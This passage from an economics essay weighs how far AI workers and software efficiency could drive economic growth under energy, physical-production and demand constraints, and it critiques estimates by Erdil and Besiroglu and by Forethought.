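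The estimate also measures the efficiency of training, but the number of AI workers depends on the computation needed to run them. More efficient training can reduce that computation too, because developers can train a smaller model for longer and then use less computation per task. A trillionfold gain in training efficiency still wouldn't reduce the computation each worker needs by a factor of a trillion. GATE's default limit on software gains is 10,000-fold, far below Forethought's figure.

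More efficient software weakens the objection that data centres can't get enough electricity, because a tenfold improvement in running efficiency is as good as having ten times as many power plants. In the earlier example, the 1,000-fold increase in computation could come entirely from software and require no extra power. But output would still rise only fourfold if physical production made up half the economy's costs and the energy supply for that production doubled.

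To raise output further, AI workers would have to relieve the physical shortage. They could design machines that need less energy, find substitutes for scarce materials or build power plants faster. Solar panels repay the energy used to make them in about a year, so the power supply could grow much faster than it does today. This is the best reply to the energy objection, because it explains how abundant intelligence could increase the scarce input. Relieving the shortage would depend on robots and permits as well as software.

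### Inferences that do not follow from a bound

A high ceiling doesn't imply fast growth. Room for 1,000-fold growth in energy use would last 26 years at 30% a year, but 234 years at 3%. Anyone arguing for the faster path has to show that people would build power plants, factories and data centres at that speed, and that customers would want the output. Erdil and Besiroglu make such an argument using models of investment, so their case doesn't rest on the ceiling alone. China's economy has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, and they consider twice the higher rate, or 30%, achievable with AI's help.

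A finite ceiling also doesn't rule out a burst of growth. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output 14-fold. If physical production made up 10% of costs at the start, computation grew 1,000-fold and the elasticity was 0.5, physical production would need only about 40% more energy. If it made up half of costs, it would need seven times as much energy, which means 21% growth a year. That would be much harder, but well short of any heat limit. Once the economy had used up the gains from cheap computation, output could grow only as fast as its energy supply.

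The number of AI workers is an equally poor guide to output. Erdil and Besiroglu's 1e17 virtual workers would be about 10 million times the human population. Suppose the workforce grew by that factor while buildings, machines and energy stayed the same, and labour initially made up 70% of costs. Output would rise 79,000-fold if the elasticity of substitution were 1, but only 3.3-fold if it were 0.5, and in the second case adding more workers would make almost no difference.

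People also have to be willing to pay for the output. A larger human population buys more food and housing, but AI workers may consume little beyond electricity and chips. If only people's purchases counted, a millionfold rise in output would require each person to consume a million times as much. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this is harder than multiplying the population, especially if AI doesn't speed up research. They point out that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would increase output by orders of magnitude without new technology. That leaves room for explosive growth, but for far less output than one would expect from 1e17 workers.
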